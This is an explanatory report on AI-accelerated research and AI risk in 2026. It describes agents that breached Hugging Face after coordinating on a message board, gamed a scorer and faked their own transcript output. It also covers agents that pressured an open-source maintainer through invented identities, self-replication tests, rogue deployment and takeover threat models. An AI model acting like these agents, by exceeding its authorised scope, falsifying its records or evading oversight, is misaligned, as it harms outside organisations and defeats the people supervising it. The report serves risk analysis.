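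Anthropic's position then changed in just over two weeks, in documents it filed for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

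The day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This rule is sensible because test scores can show that progress has doubled only after the company has done the research that produced the tested models, so a safeguard triggered by the scores would come late.

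But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The material it removed from METR's report included its forecasts for future models. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The filing gave the conclusion without that analysis, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

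Anthropic has declared its threshold met, but it is still unclear whether AI had doubled the company's pace by then. The policy compares the current pace partly with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If that expected pace is 1.2 times the old pace, as METR's guess of 80 percent implies, a doubling would require 2.4 times the old pace. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but above its central estimate. OpenAI's Critical threshold of a fivefold speed-up is above that range, although OpenAI measures progress differently.

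Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to record all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

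Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued during the delay and should make up for some of it.

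### Why twelve times faster can mean twice as fast

Even if the employees' estimate of a 12-fold gain were accurate, it would not contradict a company-wide doubling. Suppose a research project takes 40 weeks of coding and analysis, which AI can speed up, and 10 weeks of waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next, which it can't. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times faster, they take 3.3 weeks. The whole project then takes 13.3 weeks instead of 50, which is 3.75 times faster.

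In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest no faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*p*/*s* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 12, this gives 3.75. A better AI that doubled *s* to 24 would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.3, and an infinitely fast one would raise it to 5. If AI instead took over half of the remaining 10 weeks of work at the old 12-fold speed, the overall speed-up would be 5.7. Once AI is fast at most of the work, further progress depends mainly on the parts it cannot yet do.

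By the same formula, a 12-fold gain on about 55 percent of the work, with no gain on the rest, would double the overall pace. Anthropic's staff and METR could therefore both be right, the staff about their own tasks and METR about the company as a whole. It is also quite possible that the staff overestimate their gains.

The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers can partly avoid a bottleneck by changing what they do, for instance by running many small experiments instead of waiting for a few large ones. But if everyone starts more experiments, the queue for the computers they share gets longer.

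METR looked for bottlenecks in ideas for better algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Bottlenecks can still slow progress without stopping it, for example by keeping a 12-fold gain down to a twofold one.

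### When the process would sustain itself

Progress can speed up without becoming a runaway process. If Anthropic doubled its research staff, progress would probably become faster, but the new staff would not double their own number. AI systems doing research might, in effect, double theirs, because if they find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same data centre can run twice as many of them.

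Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and call the work that a given amount of computing power can do its efficiency. A simple model is

efficiency = (total research effort so far)^*r*

If *r* is 1, each doubling of total effort doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the rate at which AI adds to the total effort. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

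| Doubling total effort multiplies efficiency by | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (*r* = ½) | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 2 (*r* = 1) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 (*r* = 2) | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must therefore more than double efficiency. If efficiency less than doubles, AI still makes research faster than people could alone, but the pace slows as good ideas become harder to find. In the last row, the waiting times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. That can't happen, since software can only become so efficient, but it shows how abrupt the change could be before such limits took effect.

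The table assumes that AI does all the work, so it leaves out the bottleneck calculated earlier. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, research can never become more than five times as fast, whatever the value of *r*. A strong feedback loop therefore requires that research not get harder too quickly and that AI keep taking over the parts that people still do. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a more detailed model of whether the feedback could be strong enough in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

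The evidence on *r* is mostly indirect. METR did not observe strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which slightly favours a high value. The doubling of the company's pace is little evidence by itself, because in this model a sudden doubling of research effort doubles the pace of progress at first for any *r*. With a low *r*, the gain then fades unless effort keeps growing quickly. Stronger evidence for a high *r* would be a speed-up that keeps increasing for some time without a matching increase in staff or computing power. METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months, but the period is too short to distinguish a strong loop from a temporary gain.

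Naam argued against a strong loop, in which AI greatly speeds up the work that improves it, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although one would expect a strong loop to make them rise quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that such a loop had started at OpenAI by then, but it is less convincing about the months that followed, since the share of long research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own roughly doubled between March and October.

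A paper published in the same month takes the possibility of a strong loop more seriously. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They report that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating, by mid-2028, research projects that take people months. If that happened, AI would have taken over much of the work that now limits research to human speed. Progress could still slow afterwards if each improvement took much more effort to find than the last.

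## Have AI agents used these abilities on real systems without being asked?

In July 2026, AI agents in tests that nobody was watching live attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, whereas people had directed the espionage campaign of 2025. The agents' operators found out days or, in some cases, months later. A company that automates its research may have thousands of agents working at once, many of them in training runs and tests that are also not watched live.

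### A message board for agents

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks for a working exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and the instructions allow it to use only the specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be exploited that way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests had never been solved by any model.

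Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with its filters against hacking switched off. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages on an internal service shared by all the agents, and asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By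 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work to other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, cryptographic signatures. These arrangements did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

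Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help other agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

### Cheating a check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up.

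This is why the agents became interested in Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets, including material from similar tests. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts said they wanted the answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack when participation was rising fastest, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

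The exact split between motives is uncertain. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives and did not have time to check its work in detail. That model had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The broader conclusion that the agents were trying to pass their test by cheating is much better supported, because OpenAI reached it too.

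The agents also tried to falsify their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked command output, and all of the fakes appear to be small experiments. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Those transcripts still showed the agents preparing the fakes. Even so, a company that supervises its agents through transcripts can't assume that they are accurate.

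### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

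About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process data sets for Hugging Face, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a test application that another organisation was running on rented computers and used it as a base. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

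The company disclosed the attack three days later and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents had gone on to attack its own research systems, where they gained administrator control of a cluster and set off an alert. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own investigation, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

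OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

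Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Its monitoring caught the behaviour, but the people who saw the signs did not treat them as parts of one problem.

### Fake contributors on GitHub

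Later that month, AI agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations during a test at the UK's AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had turned off the developers' filters and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

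In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs.

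AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It stopped the runs within an hour, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

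Of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 9 (21 percent) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

### Anthropic's three breaches

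OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. In each test, Claude was told to find a flag in a simulated network and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environments.

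In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Mythos 5 carried out a supply-chain attack by publishing a harmful package in the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there. It first tried to get a phone number so it could sign up for email, but it couldn't raise the money, and it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details collected there to get further into that company's systems.

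In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is far below AISI's 10 in 122, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted only runs that breached an organisation, while AISI also counted failed attempts. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

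### What a weaker system could have done

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used all four abilities. They wrote and ran their own tools and found several flaws nobody had reported, and some worked for days. They also did a kind of research, testing ideas about the scorer and sharing the results. A much weaker system could have used the exposed login details, but probably could not have gone on to take control of several clusters.

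One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack that other agents had already worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face machine, but it tried and failed to widen its access. Weaker agents can therefore use discoveries that stronger agents post on a shared message board, which testing one agent at a time would miss.

Anthropic's cases needed much less hacking skill. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. A much weaker model could probably have broken into the same systems if it had kept trying for as long. The Python package case depended more on persistence than on technical skill.

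The AISI agent relied heavily on persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tracks as a dangerous capability. An older chatbot could have written similar messages for a person to send, but this agent also chose the targets, created the identities and carried on after a setback. It didn't convince the maintainer, so the case is better evidence of what the model would try than of how persuasive it was.

### An unrequested attack in simulation

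AISI later tested whether agents would attack targets outside their task, using a full simulation where they could not reach real systems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on such targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters were off for this test too.

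Nobody had asked for the attack, so the figures measure propensity, but they also depend on skill because they count only completed attacks. If Sol often tried and failed, the real difference in propensity is smaller than it appears. Counting attempts as well would help to separate propensity from skill.

Astra had also refused far more forbidden hacking requests than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so a model can refuse more harmful requests than another and still take more harmful actions without being asked.

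### How much the tests explain

All these agents were being tested, and there are good reasons not to treat their behaviour as typical. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents had significantly different causes and that none happened in ordinary commercial use.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which instruct an agent to break into something, and Anthropic's prompts did not limit where Claude could look. But OpenAI's instructions did set limits, and the agents understood them. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking test also tried to compromise the shared service, to get some files it needed.

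Training seems to have encouraged this behavior. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-scope probing increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure.

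Safeguards were also missing during the incident. OpenAI reports from its own preliminary experiments that the scaffold and instructions it uses in its products can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A separate AI reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. If these results hold up, customers faced a much lower risk than the incident suggests.

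However, developers routinely run models without these protections in their own research. A hundredfold reduction would also be less reassuring if there were very many agents. By a crude calculation, it would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had found the login details that started the attack. But it might also have left too few agents for a message board to form, so the effect on a group is hard to predict from the effect on one agent.

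Faulty environments contributed to all three cases. Of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board, 93 percent were among those no model had ever solved, so impossible tasks were a major cause. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, and OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws rather than by using access left open to them. Broken tools and impossible requests are common in ordinary work, so an agent that responds to them by attacking other people's systems is not safe to deploy with broad access.

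The agents may not have known that their targets were real, though AISI's evidence on this is mixed. Mythos 5 at first recognised that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. That belief makes its intentions look less bad, but the package still ran on 15 real systems.

Opus 4.7, however, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. One of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, though it warns against concluding much from three cases. Astra's results in AISI's simulation suggest the opposite, at least for OpenAI's models.

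None of this looks like a plan to harm people or seize power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents can therefore do serious damage while pursuing something as trivial as a test score. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a data set's owner because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from people, but they also found that no agent tried to alert a human and only three to six considered it.

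### The pauses that followed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

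The new controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would pause training, testing and using its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

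Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra by late October.

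## How could these abilities combine into a catastrophe, and what could stop it?

The incidents of 2026 lasted hours or days, and they ended when the runs finished or people shut the agents out. Even so, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers what happened at OpenAI a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In a catastrophe, nobody would stop the damage in time. There might be too many attacks to handle at once, the system might be running on machines its developer can't reach, or the developer might depend on the systems it should be checking.

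Each of these outcomes requires a chain of steps. As with an agent's long tasks, a modest improvement at every step greatly raises the chance of completing the chain. Many of the steps rely on the same few abilities, so one better model can make nearly all of them easier.

### Attacks at scale, directed by people

A hostile state that wanted to disable thousands of organisations in another country would need a capable model that will follow its orders, a way into each network, and enough automation to run thousands of intrusions at once. It would then have to turn that access into severe and lasting damage before the victims could respond.

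Getting the model takes no AI ability, because the state can wait a few months for a comparable open-weight one. Breaking in takes hacking skill, and GPT-6.2 Astra has already taken over a hardened but unmonitored network from the inside. Running many intrusions at once takes autonomy. At Astra's median cost of $168 per success, 10,000 successes would cost about $1.7 million, a trivial sum for a state. The real cost would be higher, since many attempts would fail and people would still have to make some decisions, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

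AI could also make worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, harder to stop. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, expect that an AI-driven worm could find flaws in systems it had never seen and adapt as defenders responded. Fixing one flaw might then no longer be enough to stop it.

The least plausible step is turning access into a catastrophe. NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage, so it would take at least twenty such attacks to reach the hundreds of billions in Shevlane's definition of extreme risk. To kill many people, attackers would probably have to disrupt something like electricity or water treatment for a long time. The evidence that AI can attack such equipment comes from simulations like Cooling Tower, but real plants differ from one another, and some can fall back on manual control.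 Motives limit the danger too, because a ransom gang needs victims who can pay and a state risks retaliation. A catastrophe is most plausible where thousands of organisations depend on the same software, since a single flaw could expose them all.

### A system that copies itself

Autonomous replication combines several of the other abilities. A system has to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtain money or computers, install a working copy, and keep that copy running when people try to remove it. Air and colleagues recount that METR described this threat model in 2024, treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

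AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the parts of self-replication separately, with 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, setting up on new computers and staying on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. This is a generous standard, because an agent with a 7 percent chance on each attempt would meet it if the attempts were independent. RepliBench also did not test whether a model could carry out the whole process.

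AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of those tasks over time, including passing identity checks at financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Raising money may be one of the harder parts in practice, since Mythos 5 couldn't raise enough for a phone number when it attacked the Python registry.

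In a May 2026 test, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a server with a deliberate flaw, copy a model and its scaffold onto the server, and start the copy. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. The table shows how far some of the models got, leaving out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the time.

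| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers link the rise from 6 to 81 percent to better hacking and coding. The table suggests the rise came from better coding, because Opus 4 already broke into the server every time. The target was too easy to show whether hacking had improved.

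In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It used a different flaw at each stop, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

These targets were much softer than most company networks. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. The agents also didn't have to work out which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues reply that companies that run AI move large model files all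 the time. Those companies are also the most likely to own suitable hardware, so O'Reilly's objection is weakest for the networks most at risk.

### When copies would multiply

The number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes *a* attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability *s*, then *a* × *s* must be greater than 1. A copy therefore needs 17 attempts at a success rate of 6 percent, but only two at 81 percent.

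Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. That would leave time for at least 240 attempts, so an agent would probably run out of suitable targets before it ran out of time. It would need unmonitored machines with powerful enough chips and an exploitable flaw. Air and colleagues consider finding such machines the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. In Palisade's public simulator, where the supply of targets is unlimited, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling their number about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit.

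Smaller models could run on far more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate.

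Copies on such devices would double only every few days. At one doubling every three days, reaching 13,000 copies would take about six weeks. But the copies would be hard to stop, because there would be no data centre to switch off and few people check their television boxes for intruders.

Self-replicating models would cause a catastrophe only if the copies did harm on a large scale. A swarm of small models would probably behave more like a computer worm that is very hard to remove than a rival to humanity. The strongest models could do much more damage, but they need specialised hardware, and their developers guard the weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over other people's machines, but OpenAI could still stop them because it controlled the model they ran on.

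In none of the tests described here did defenders try to remove a replicating system. Continuing to run despite such efforts is therefore the least proven step, and probably the one most likely to fail once a system has found suitable machines.

### Research that outruns its safeguards

A developer's own research could go wrong before any model leaves the company's systems. AI systems that are good at research and coding speed up progress, as they seem to have done at Anthropic. A new model could then gain a dangerous ability before anyone has built the tests or safeguards for it. If staff use it anyway, it may get out of control, or someone may steal or misuse it.

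This chain of events is easiest to break at the decision to go ahead, because a developer can wait until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI partly did so in August and September 2026. But competition makes waiting harder, and a developer that fails to notice the new ability has no reason to wait. Even specialist testers can misjudge what a new model will be able to do, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

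Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. Suppose a model learns in training that cheating earns rewards, and the developer uses copies of it to grade its successor's training tasks. The copies overlook the same kind of cheating, training rewards it again, and the successor cheats more skilfully. This could happen without the model planning it, but a model with aims of its own might plant such flaws deliberately. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* argues that even systems of roughly human ability pose a serious danger of sabotage.

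To spread a flaw this way, a model needs research skill, enough autonomy to work without close review, and a way to get the flaw past the successor's tests. There is evidence for parts of this. OpenAI found that cheating increased during some of its training runs, and several agents experimented with faking their own records. But none of the incidents in the previous section involved an agent planting a flaw in its successor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. Anthropic's newer models are far more capable, so that rating is now of limited use.

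The flaw is probably easiest to stop at review. If a reviewer catches a third of bad changes, as Anthropic's automated one did in a retrospective test, a saboteur has a 67 percent chance of getting one change through but less than a 2 percent chance of getting ten through, assuming the reviewer catches each one independently and a single discovery exposes the rest. But the bugs in that test were honest mistakes, and a reviewing model with the same flaw as the saboteur might catch none of the changes.

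An AI system used inside the company that developed it could also start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. The company already has the weights and computers, so the system would not have to steal or rent them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models and their step-by-step reasoning. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

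The study is a limited check on the industry because any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or relevant to its main assessment. Four months later, the agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters, which fits METR's description fairly well.

### Could human-level copies overpower humanity?

Bostrom's machine needed superhuman abilities to gain power over people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that systems no more capable than people could do the same if there were enough of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they would succeed.

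Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research that lets the same computers run more copies.

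The estimate follows from a simple division:

copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ per second, the result is about 320 million copies. If training takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and each copy uses the same amount, the result is about 32,000, the workforce of a large company. Running a copy does take little compute compared with training, but the number of copies could differ from Karnofsky's figure by several orders of magnitude.

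His other premises are less certain. The copies would have to match a skilled person at any remote work, but current agents still have trouble judging which research is worth doing. The copies would also have to cooperate. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board showed that agents can organise themselves without being told to, but they were trying to pass a test, and at least one refused to join the attack.

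Most importantly, the copies would need computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent servers, or disguise their own use of a company's servers as ordinary work. He expects that people would make this much easier by giving AI systems control of businesses, robots and weapons because it was profitable. The premise that the copies could secure such computers is the weakest one if people keep control of the data centres, but it is much stronger if they hand over control voluntarily.

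One reply to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of systems could overpower the rest. He answers that this doesn't help if the systems side with one another against people. That would require many separately trained systems to share the same hostile aim, a much stronger assumption than one developer making one bad model. The assumption is more plausible if developers copy each other's training methods or use each other's models to produce training data.

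Karnofsky also expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. Developers did respond to the warnings of 2026 with pauses and tighter controls, though OpenAI had another incident within weeks. Karnofsky's argument is good evidence that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is, because it assumes that the AIs are hostile and coordinated.

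### Is ability the same as power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against such scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, meaning how much it can change the world. Power depends on access, money, equipment and other people's consent. A brilliant system with none of these can do little, so Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting what AI systems may control rather than how capable they become.

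They also expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, as electricity did. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and regulators, insurers and customers demand caution where mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, people will have time to find and correct problems.

Ability and power are different, but hacking ability can produce power directly, because an AI can use it to gain access that nobody decided to grant. OpenAI intended its agents to have no internet access, but the agents used their hacking skill to get it.

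Slow adoption is a more convincing prediction for hospitals than for software companies. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent messages for hours. The company withdrew it briefly, and people then went back to using it. If one careless institution's agents can reach everyone's computers, caution at other institutions does little to protect the world. AI developers are also among the fastest adopters, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent dangerous research at their own companies.

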